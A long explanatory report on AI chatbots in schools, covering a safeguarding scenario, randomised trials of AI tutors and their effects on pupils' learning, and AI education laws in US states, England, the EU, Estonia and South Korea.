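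Once the safeguarding lead knows, she should follow the same steps however she found out. She or a colleague Ellie trusts should talk to Ellie privately, take her seriously and not promise to keep it secret. Phoning home first could put Ellie in more danger, so the lead has to consider that risk before telling either parent. Because Ellie appears to be suffering harm, the lead should refer her to children's social care immediately, and to the police if appropriate. Data protection law does not prevent the lead from sharing the transcript for this purpose. A social worker should decide on the next steps within one working day, so by Wednesday if the lead makes the referral on Tuesday. The school should write down what it knew, what it decided and why.

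In the United States, teachers usually have a personal legal duty to report suspected abuse to the state's child protection agency or the police, and in many states telling the principal does not fulfil that duty. Club volunteers work under their own organisations' safeguarding rules.

Ellie might also have been writing a story. In that case the alert leads to an awkward ten minutes with a member of staff, which does little harm if that person starts with a question but much more if they start by phoning her mother. The school can reduce both kinds of error by having the teacher tell the class, before the lesson begins, that the chatbot cannot get help for anyone, that an adult may read what they write, and who to speak to if something is wrong.

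## What the evidence says about learning

Supervising children's chatbot use can keep them safe, but it doesn't show whether they learn from it. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University listed 52 studies strong enough to show how AI affects learning or teaching, rather than how people think it does. Of these, 42 covered tools that students use themselves, but most of those students were at university. Fewer than 20 of the 52 studies involved school-age pupils.

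The best studies are randomised trials. Researchers choose at random which pupils get the AI tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Everyone then takes a test without AI, because a child who writes a better essay with a chatbot's help hasn't necessarily become a better writer.

Researchers usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil in the middle of the group ahead of about 4% of the others, and a gain of 0.25 would move them ahead of about 10%.

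### Answers or hints in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, reports on nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged about 14 to 17. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions in which the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

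The researchers varied only how the classes practised. Some classes used their textbooks and notes, others used "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third group used "GPT Tutor". Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT Tutor's instructions included the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints and never the full solution.

Pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice sessions than those using textbooks, and pupils using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

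The loss was smaller than the percentages make it sound. In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the textbook group averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the GPT Base pupils averaged about 27. That gap is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, on topics that made up about 15% of the term's maths. It is still a worrying loss for a tool that was supposed to help. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but despite its effect on practice scores, pupils learned no more with it than with a textbook.

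Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, so a survey like the one for Pip would probably have missed the harm.

### How a chatbot can replace the thinking

The usual explanation for the harm is that the chatbot does the thinking that pupils would have learned from. In one practice problem, pupils had to find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil working alone has to find the slope of the given line (2/3), remember that parallel lines have the same slope, write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and rearrange it to get 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Using the rule about slopes in practice makes it easier to remember in the exam, when she has no help.

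If a student asks GPT Base for the answer, she gets the final answer without practising any of the steps. GPT Tutor was instructed to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines, so she would have to do at least some of the work.

GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the exam results. If pupils had learned wrong methods from GPT Base, they should have repeated them in the exam. Bastani and colleagues found instead that GPT Base's errors in reasoning lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Most pupils seem to have copied without reading closely, since the most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Practice marks counted towards their grades, which gave them a good reason to copy, so a teacher who doesn't grade practice might see less of it.

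A much larger dataset from the United States fits the same explanation. For *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a maths practice platform, covering students from grade 5 to college. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 70% of the text problems right would, with that drop, get about 64% right.

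The study was not randomised, and its records don't show who used AI, so something else may have changed the results on text problems. Four of the five researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. But it is hard to explain without chatbots why results fell mainly on the problems a chatbot can easily solve. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian's worry that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science.

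*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a later test without it. Some of the gain lasted a week among students who had used AI to explain things, but it faded among those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed from the start.

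In an English trial, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes or doing both. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, the pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Pupils still preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more. Taking notes makes pupils decide what matters and put it in their own words, whereas a chatbot can select and phrase the material for them.

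### A teacher between the chatbot and the pupil

The most closely supervised trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi, 2025), tested an AI tutor for seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. It ran on Eedi's maths website, which schools use in lessons. When pupils got a question wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or an online chat with a human tutor. In some chats, chosen at random, the tutor wrote every message. In the others, Google's LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching, drafted the messages, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

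After a chat, with or without AI, pupils corrected their mistake more than 90% of the time, compared with 65% after a hint. The first question on the next topic, which pupils answered without help, is a better sign of learning. They got it right 66.2% of the time after an AI-drafted chat, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint.

The AI's advantage over tutors alone is uncertain, although Google and Eedi call it "clear". The estimate is 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI drafts may have made no difference. The evidence for their ten-point lead over the prewritten hints is much stronger. The trial compared qualified teachers using AI with the same teachers working without it, so it is weak evidence of what a chatbot would achieve alone.

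In 3,617 of LearnLM's drafts, the tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful, and they approved about three quarters of the drafts with at most a tiny change. The most common reason for an edit (44% of edits) was pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. Without supervision, LearnLM would probably have been accurate, but it might have annoyed pupils into giving up.

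Teachers can also supervise by running the lesson instead of checking messages. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google and Fab AI (2026) enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the 48 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is designed to ask questions more than answer them, in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher set the aim and the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class discussed the work afterwards.

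The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than classes with ordinary lessons on a test that an outside company wrote and ran. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Some of the gain may come from tablets, working in pairs or novelty. Google and Fab AI say the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress, a figure that reflects how slowly pupils usually progress in low- and middle-income countries. Only 5% of pupils' conversations were mainly attempts to get answers.

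In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot after school for six weeks with a teacher guiding them. On a test of English, AI knowledge and computer skills, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not take part.

In other trials, only the adult uses the AI. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to human tutors during online maths sessions. In a US trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by at least 4 percentage points, and the pupils of the weakest tutors gained most. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that a joint review of AI tutoring by two Stanford centres, one for tutoring and one for AI in education, found the strongest results when AI supported human tutors and much less convincing results for AI alone.

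A teacher's involvement helps only if she uses her own judgement. In spring 2025, Sungu and colleagues gave some of 193 teachers in a Turkish private school chain a GPT-4o assistant for one term. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely changed. Their 2,816 pupils did not know about the assistant, but those whose teachers had it became less motivated and less confident. Their average exam scores did not change, though pupils of the lower-performing teachers did worse. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce materials in the same way that pupils use it as an "answer machine". Banning pupils from using AI therefore does not remove the risk to learning, because their teachers may still give them unchecked AI-generated worksheets.

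### Tutors that pupils ignore

The longest trial tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a US nonprofit that offers free online lessons and practice. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, most of them aged 11 to 14, for two school years. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy in their daily remedial maths sessions, with Khanmigo set to coach them rather than give answers. Each year, they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the other pupils.

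Khanmigo probably contributed little to the gains, which were about what Khan Academy's practice exercises produce on their own. Chalkbeat reported that pupils mostly ignored it, asked it off-topic questions or tried to get it to give them the answers. Oreopoulos said that a keen pupil could already use it as a good tutor, but that most pupils don't.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this trial. EdWorkingPapers, the website that published the paper, lists press coverage that includes an article reporting no learning gains and a review by Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stressing a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Khan's figure is an estimate for pupils who took an active part all year, and it covers the whole programme, not just the chatbot. The article is wrong that the programme produced no gains, but the chatbot itself may not have produced any.

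Pupils make little use of other AI tutors too. In two trials that the Stanford centres reviewed, 40% to 47% of pupils never opened the AI tutor. Stanford also studied a programme that expected two 30-minute sessions a week, but pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Schools therefore have to choose between a chatbot that gives answers, which pupils will use but may learn less from, and one that withholds answers, which is safer but which many pupils won't use.

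A rule about when pupils may move on can help. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested AI hints and explanations in a maths practice program with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8. Some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while others could move on freely. A week later, the AI had made no overall difference. It had slowed pupils down, so they practised fewer questions. Under the three-in-a-row rule, though, pupils with AI did better on one type of question they had practised. The gain was small, but it makes sense that pupils read a hint more carefully when they can't skip the question.

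### Which features make a difference

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning. They could not tell which features matter most.

The evidence for hints over answers is weaker than the Turkish trial alone suggests. In another trial, 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the right answer with an explanation than from one that started with encouragement and hints. This fits older research on worked examples, which found that beginners often learn more from studying a full solution than from trying to work one out. Among 122 high school pupils in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step also helped more than one that gave only the solution. The problem seems to be answers without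 explanations, which pupils can copy without understanding them.

GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, so it is unclear from the Turkish trial whether the hints or the teachers' material prevented the harm. Generic study advice seems to add little. Among 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, a chatbot with added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

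The order of the exercises may also matter. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 770 Taiwanese high school pupils took a five-month programming course with the same GPT-4o tutor. Some pupils got exercises in a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and the others got a sequence that software adjusted to each pupil's behaviour. The adjusted sequence raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations. Because every pupil had the tutor, the trial doesn't show whether the tutor itself helped.

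AI feedback on finished work is less likely to replace a pupil's thinking, because the pupil has to write something first. Among 391 German pupils in grades 10 and 11, essay feedback from GPT-4 and from teachers led to similar revisions and similar later writing. Feedback that works about as well as her own would help a teacher with 30 essays to mark.

### The Brookings report

The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, drew a more pessimistic conclusion in January 2026. Its report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, is the result of what it calls a "premortem", in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why, while there is still time to change it. For more than a year, researchers held interviews, focus groups and consultations with teachers, pupils, parents, technology specialists and others in 50 countries, and also reviewed the research. ThinkTankWeekly,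 which summarises think tanks' reports, counts more than 500 participants and 400 studies.

In a Brookings report, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues conclude that, on the current path, the potential risks of generative AI to students overshadow the benefits. They argue that the risks and benefits differ in kind, because the risks undermine the basic development children need to enjoy the benefits at all. For example, a child who never learns to read critically can't make good use of a tool that produces endless text. The researchers also think there is time to change course.

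This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. A teacher in a focus group can see that her pupils hand homework to a chatbot, but she can't tell how much they would have learned without it. A premortem is also designed to find ways things could go wrong, so it will produce a long list of risks whether or not they are likely. William Penuel's *NEPC Review* (2026), for an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, praised the report's breadth but found that it does not systematically weigh the evidence.

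The report is most useful on harms that few trials measure, such as damage to children's trust in their teachers. On learning itself, the trials support the narrower conclusion that an unrestricted chatbot can make practice less useful, while lessons a teacher plans around a chatbot have produced gains in a few places. No trial has compared all the risks with all the benefits.

### What the trials leave out

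| Trial | Pupils | AI model or tool | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Nearly 1,000, aged about 14–17 | GPT-4 | Four 90-minute sessions | About −0.2 SD with answers, none with hints |
| Google and Eedi, UK | 165, aged 13–15 | LearnLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash), checked by tutors | 7 weeks | 5.5 points above tutors alone, uncertain |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763, aged 13 or older | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 8 weeks | +0.26 SD |
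| Oreopoulos and Low, US | 18 middle schools, ages about 11–14 | Khanmigo, on OpenAI's models | 2 school years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, probably from the practice exercises |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, US | 6,997, aged about 11–14 | AI hints in a practice program | Test one week later | No overall gain |

SD = standard deviations

The biggest gap in the evidence is on children under 13. Only five of the studies of students' own use of AI in Walker and colleagues' tables include children under 13, and none includes a child younger than about 10. Two of the five cover Coursemojo, a reading and writing program for American sixth-graders. Pupils who used it did better on state tests, but it was not randomly assigned, and one of the two studies found no difference on a second test.

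There are only scattered results for younger children. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes a trial of Rori, a maths tutor that gives hints first and the worked solution last. The trial involved about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9, and those who used Rori gained 0.36 standard deviations. Walker and colleagues' tables do not include this trial. A paper on training primary teachers, *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, mentions one promising study of a ChatGPT tool for word problems but warns against generalising from it. Young children are still learning to notice when they don't understand something, and even the Turkish teenagers misjudged their own understanding. Younger children may well be worse at this, but nobody has run the equivalent trial with eight-year-olds.

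There is even less evidence for clubs and camps. The Nigerian programme met after school, but it was close to an ordinary lesson with a teacher. The trials mostly measured pupils' performance on tests and set tasks, while a science club may care more about whether children come back next week with questions. In several trials pupils enjoyed AI but did not learn more from it, and that lack of learning gains matters less to a club than to a school.

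Most trials lasted weeks, and only the Khanmigo trial ran for two years. A child who uses a chatbot for homework from age 10 to 16 might lose far more than the Turkish pupils did in six hours, or might learn to use it well. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last long term.

The models are also out of date. The newest in the table is Gemini 3.0 Pro, from November 2025, while Walker and colleagues edited their review with Gemini 3.5 and ChatGPT 5.6. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than the GPT-4 of 2023. That probably doesn't remove the harm in the Turkish trial, which came from pupils copying answers, and a more accurate chatbot is even more tempting to copy from. Better models might still be better tutors, particularly if they stop asking questions at the right point.

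Larger British trials should help with some of this. Eedi and Google have begun a second trial, with 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 over 12 weeks, which will use a standardised maths test instead of questions from Eedi's own website. A separate trial of Eedi, planned for 2026–27, will involve about 5,900 pupils, with a particular focus on those from low-income families. Year 8 pupils are 12 or 13, so even these trials will provide almost no evidence about primary school.

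## What governments require of schools

Governments are making rules on AI in schools without waiting for trials with eight-year-olds. Some require every school district to write a policy, forbid particular uses or require lessons about AI, and a few supply the tools. A ban on AI grading restricts how teachers grade essays, while a district can write a policy that changes nothing in their classrooms.

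FutureEd counted 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching in 27 US states during the 2026 session, and 11 had become law by 10 June. There were more than 50 bills in 21 states in the 2025 session, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology analysis reported in *States Put ‘Unprecedented’ Attention on AI’s Role in Schools* (Langreo, 2026).

Other counts differ because they include different things. MultiState had already found 134 bills in 31 states by March, but its count included bills on universities. In May, ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) listed eight states with enacted laws, and two of its examples, from Oregon and Washington, regulate suppliers rather than schools.

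Counting bills also misses rules that other bodies make. In September, Florida's Board of Education decided that parents must opt in before their children use AI teaching tools directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). The rule covers public schools, including charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of the district.

According to *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* (Miller, 2026), companies have put up little formal opposition to the new state laws, although differences between the laws could make it harder to sell AI to schools.

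### Ohio's duty to have a policy

Tennessee and Ohio were the first states to require districts to adopt AI policies. Tennessee's deadline was the start of the 2024–25 school year. By October 2025, 34 states had published guidance, K-12 Dive reported.

The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state education department to publish a model policy by 31 December 2025, and every school district, charter school and specialist science and technology school to adopt its own policy by 1 July 2026. The law does not specify what a local policy must contain, and it does not prohibit AI from making any particular decision.

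Ohio districts may use the state's model AI policy as written or adapt it, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026). This helps a small district with no lawyer, which can comply at a single board meeting. But the law firm KJK warns in *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the model makes a district compliant without making it safe, and that the gap between compliance and safety is widest in special education. The warning is fair, since a board can adopt a template that few of its teachers will read.

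### The five state laws of 2026

Oklahoma, Maryland, Idaho, Virginia and Utah all passed laws in 2026 that require local policies, and most of them go further than Ohio's.

| State | Who must adopt a policy, and by when | Decisions AI may not make |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2025 law) | Districts, charter schools and science and technology schools, by 1 July 2026 | None named |
| Oklahoma | District boards, before the 2027–28 school year | AI may not be the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, retention or other high-stakes decisions |
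| Maryland | Local school systems, by 22 October 2026 | None named in the text the Senate passed in March |
| Idaho | Districts and charter schools; the law gives no date | The law protects teachers from replacement; the state framework bars AI grading |
| Virginia | School boards; the law gives no date | Certain high-stakes decisions may not rest on AI alone; the state education department defines which |
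| Utah | Districts and charter schools, before 1 July 2027 | Generative AI may not independently grade work or decide placement, discipline, progression or eligibility for a programme |

Oklahoma's ban on AI in high-stakes decisions has applied since 1 July 2026, but the Legislature gave school boards until the 2027–28 school year to say who approves AI tools and which uses they prohibit. The word "primary" qualifies the ban, so a principal may still read an AI summary of a pupil's record before suspending the pupil, and it would be hard to prove how much the summary influenced the decision.

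Another clause in the Oklahoma act requires an educator to review what an AI tool produces before it is used in instruction or feedback, even if the tool is student-facing. A chatbot that answers a child within seconds can't meet that condition. The British trial in which tutors approved each message before the pupil saw it would meet it, but few schools could work that way. The clause looks much stricter than legislators probably intended. They evidently expected schools to use student-facing tools, since the same act lets parents opt their children out of them. The state's guidance will have to explain what counts as review.

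Maryland's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act on 26 May, according to LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026). The act requires each school system to have a policy within 120 days after the state publishes its guidance. Richard Kincaid, an assistant state superintendent, told the local broadcaster WBOC that the deadline is 22 October.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), as passed by the Senate in March, also requires each school system to appoint an AI coordinator and use a state scoring guide to choose tools. That version does not prohibit AI from making any particular decision. MultiState said in March that Maryland would ban AI from high-stakes decisions, but K-12 Dive's August summary of the new laws mentions such a ban only in Oklahoma's. Kincaid calls human oversight non-negotiable in the state guidance, so any limit in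 Maryland may come from that guidance.

Maryland's act sets up a group to study how schools use AI and recommend improvements to the guidance, but the group's first report is due on 1 December 2027, more than a year after the districts' deadline. In September the group did not appear to have met, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), from the state's association of counties. State training for about 120,000 school employees should be ready by June 2027, also after the districts' policies are due.

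Many Maryland districts had AI policies before the state required them. Worcester County began work on its policy about two years before the requirement. Under Wicomico County's draft policy, pupils would have to cite AI as they would any other source, and a staff committee would define the line between acceptable help and cheating.

Idaho requires every school district and charter school to adopt a policy on generative AI. *Policy adoption* (Idaho Statutes, 2026) sets no deadline, but each policy must match a state framework. The State Board of Education approved the framework on 12 August, but the Legislature must also approve it before it can take effect for the 2027–28 school year (Idaho EdNews, 2026).

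Idaho Statutes' *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework* (2026) requires the state's framework to ensure that generative AI does not replace or eliminate a human teacher. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1227* (2026) did not contain that clause as introduced, so legislators must have added it before passage. The framework goes further and bars educators from using AI to grade pupils' work at any level, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho State Board of Education adopts new AI guidelines* (2026).

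Some people in Idaho thought the law forced schools to use AI, but Debbie Critchfield, the state superintendent, told reporters, "There's nothing in it that compels anyone to utilize AI." Oklahoma's act states that it doesn't require any school to use AI.

Virginia's law, *Artificial intelligence system use and safety in instructional settings* in the Code of Virginia, requires the state education department to write guidance and school boards to adopt and enforce policies that match it. The law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Williams Mullen, but it sets no deadline for the guidance or the policies. The guidance must address prohibitions on relying solely on AI for certain high-stakes decisions, but the department chooses which decisions.

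Virginia requires any approved use of AI in teaching to let teachers read their pupils' conversations with it, and to let staff monitor use through dashboards and automatic alerts. An ordinary Gemini school account seems to fail the transcript requirement, because Google keeps the transcripts in an archive that teachers can't search. Virginia also has $2 million for a pilot programme, and districts that take part must measure the effect on pupils' learning and teachers' workload.

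Utah's law is the most detailed of the five. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) gave the state board until 1 December 2026 to publish a model policy. A district must hold a public meeting, then adopt the model or its own version before 1 July 2027. If it does not, the model becomes its policy, and the state may withhold some technology funding until the district complies.

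The model policy must forbid pupils to use generative AI for academic work unless a teacher authorises it for a specific purpose. Teachers may use only approved student-facing tools, and schools must tell parents in writing when they use generative AI in class. The model policy also bars biometric surveillance (tracking people by their faces, voices or other bodily features) and psychological profiling. A district's policy need only be "based on" the model, which could let the district soften these terms, but it risks losing the state funding if the two policies are inconsistent.

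Utah's model policy bans nearly all classroom screen time from kindergarten, which children start at about five, to grade 3. But the law defines screen time as using a device without instruction, guidance or interaction from a teacher, so a teacher could still project a chatbot's answers for six-year-olds to discuss. In grades 4 to 6 of elementary school, pupils may use school technology only under direct supervision and for a defined academic purpose.

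### Thirty essays in six states

A high school teacher who enters a chatbot's suggested grades for 30 essays without reading the essays breaks the law in Oklahoma, because AI is then the whole basis for the grades. Utah's model policy would also forbid this, and so would Idaho's framework once it takes effect. In Ohio, and probably in Maryland, it depends on her district. In Virginia, it depends on whether the state education department treats a grade as a high-stakes decision, which it might not do for a single essay.

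A teacher might read and grade every essay herself, then ask a chatbot for a second opinion and change three grades. Oklahoma and Utah seem to allow this, but Idaho's framework apparently does not. Idaho's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge how much the chatbot influenced her, but it also rules out a check that might catch a tired teacher's mistake.

These lists cover decisions that adults make about children. The laws do less about pupils copying from a chatbot, which caused the harm in the Turkish trial. Utah's requirement that a teacher authorise each use comes closest to addressing this, but it works only if the teacher can tell when pupils ignore it. A New York State bill, A.9190, would go much further by barring most classroom AI below ninth grade, but it was still a proposal when FutureEd updated its count in June.

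### Money and advice from Washington

No federal law specifies whether pupils in American schools may use AI. In July, Turner (2026) described in *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school* how 98 teenagers met at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston to write rules for pupils' use of AI.

Federal policy has mostly encouraged adoption. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, which directs federal agencies but doesn't require schools to do anything. It set up a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students and teachers, and told agencies to seek partnerships with companies that would supply teaching materials on AI. It also told the Education Department to favour AI in its grants for teacher training.

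The Education Department followed in July 2025 with a letter telling schools that they could spend existing federal money on AI, including for tutoring and teaching materials, as long as they followed the law. It also proposed making AI a priority in its grants. In a grant competition, the department can give extra points to applicants who address a priority, or accept only those applicants, so districts have a reason to include AI in their applications. The priority does not affect the much larger sums that the federal government distributes by formula, for example according to how many poor children live in a district.

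The department could not do much more without Congress, because federal law forbids it to control what schools teach. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for a bill that would override many of them but spare those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. Laws like Oklahoma's and Utah's, which set rules for how public schools use AI, seem to fit that exception.

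The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health, issued advice on screen time in May 2026. The advice has no legal force, but districts and parents can cite it when arguing for limits. The federal government can therefore encourage a district to buy AI and warn it about screens in the same year, and the district does not have to act on either.

### Rules that require lessons about AI

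Some states require all pupils to take lessons on AI. According to FutureEd, Alabama requires every pupil to pass a computer science course that includes AI in order to graduate from high school, starting with the class of 2032. Utah's H.B. 218 creates a compulsory digital skills course in grade 7 or 8 that covers AI literacy, cybersecurity and privacy.

Under most such proposals, the AI course counts towards an existing requirement in maths, science or another subject, rather than adding to the credits pupils need. This makes it cheaper to introduce, but it displaces something else. Schools have an extra reason to act because PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, will assess AI literacy for the first time in 2029.

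Since September 2025, Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. England's revised national curriculum, due in schools in September 2028, gives more attention to digital literacy and misinformation.

A state can require lessons about AI and still ban pupils from using AI tools, because pupils could pass the course without ever having a school chatbot account.

### England lets schools choose

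England has no national ban on pupils' use of generative AI and no law specifically requiring schools to have an AI policy. The Department for Education's policy paper on generative AI in education leaves the choice to each school. The department says pupils should use the technology only with appropriate safeguards, such as close supervision and tools with filtering and monitoring. It also says schools should follow suppliers' age limits and weigh the benefits of a use against its risks.

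The conditions on this permission are looser than they sound, because "close supervision" has no legal definition and a primary school and a sixth form college can read it very differently. The product safety standards add detail on how a tool should behave, and the statutory safeguarding guidance covers filtering and monitoring, but neither settles whether a particular class should use a chatbot.

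The department is also less strict than Idaho about using AI for marking. In training materials published in June 2025, it suggested that teachers could use AI for low-stakes marking, such as homework quizzes, if they checked the results. Under the exam boards' joint rules, it is cheating for pupils to submit AI-generated work as their own in coursework that counts towards qualifications.

In January 2026 the government also announced plans to provide AI tutoring tools for secondary pupils, which it expects to reach schools by the end of 2027. The tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Results from the larger Eedi trial may come in time to influence them.

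### The EU regulates AI used on pupils

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state. Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, describes the Act's approach to education as regulating "AI used on pupils rather than AI used by them".

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a school cannot use camera software that tells the teacher which pupils look bored. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers software that judges a pupil's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that looks for distress in what she writes, because the meaning of a text is not biometric data. The maximum fine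 for companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act treats four other uses in education as "high-risk", which means that they are legal under strict conditions:

- deciding who gets into a school, or which school a pupil goes to
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including to decide what they should study next
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
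- watching for cheating during tests

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. A school that uses one must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, and tell pupils that it helps make decisions about them. A public school must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system. An AI system that only does a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless it profiles individual pupils.

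Schools and suppliers do not have to meet these conditions until 2 December 2027. The conditions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers need were late, and in 2026 the EU amended the act to postpone the date for high-risk uses in education. The ban on emotion recognition was not postponed, so for now it is the main part of the act that limits how schools use AI on pupils.

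The high-risk category makes more sense as protection against unfair decisions, such as an admissions system that marks down applicants from poor areas, and was not designed to protect learning. GPT Base, the chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey, would probably not be high-risk, because it only answered questions. The tutor in Taiwan that chose each pupil's next exercise probably would be, even though it raised scores, because it evaluated pupils to steer their learning.

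The act mostly requires the supplier of an ordinary homework chatbot to make clear that the pupil is dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Governments that want to restrict children's own use have to make separate rules. Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026, and Italy's law requires parental consent for children under 14.

### Estonia's chatbots and South Korea's textbooks

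Some governments supply AI to schools as well as regulating it. Estonia and South Korea both began national programmes in 2025, but South Korea's lost its official status within five months.

In February 2025 Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme that the government and private companies run through a joint foundation. In its first year it aimed to reach 3,000 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, aged about 16 and 17. It gave them general chatbots through agreements with suppliers such as OpenAI instead of commissioning its own software. Teachers received training and accounts before pupils did. The organisers also wanted a version for pupils that guides them with questions, which is a sensible response to trials like the Turkish one.

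The plan for the programme's second year, from September 2026, was to add 38,000 pupils, from vocational schools and a new intake, and another 2,000 teachers. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI to measure the effects on learning. The number of accounts shows only that the foundation delivered what it promised, so the researchers' results will matter more.

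South Korea's education ministry asked publishers to write AI textbooks in maths, English and computer science that would adapt to each pupil and show teachers who was falling behind. The first reached schools in March 2025, for grades that included pupils aged eight and nine. The ministry had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests from parents and teachers it let schools choose, and about a third adopted them.

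In December 2024, parliament voted to strip the books of textbook status, but the acting president vetoed the bill. After a change of government, parliament passed a similar law in August 2025. The textbooks became supplementary material, which schools may use but which has no guaranteed funding. The news site Rest of World reported that the number of schools using them fell from 4,095 in the first semester to 2,095 in the second. Teachers and pupils complained of technical faults, factual errors and extra work. The government had spent about 1.2 trillion won (more than $800 million), and publishers had invested heavily because they expected every school to buy the textbooks.

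Starting with older pupils, training teachers first and using existing chatbots all seem wise, but two countries are too few to show which of these choices mattered. Estonia has about 1.3 million people and South Korea about 52 million, so Estonia's foundation can know most of its schools personally. South Korea's programme also belonged to a government that fell, and the vote might have gone against even a better textbook.

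The two programmes put different amounts of money at risk. If Estonia's pupils stop using the chatbots, the foundation can let the agreements lapse. South Korea paid for products that were useful only if schools taught with them, and did so before anyone had tested them on a large number of children.

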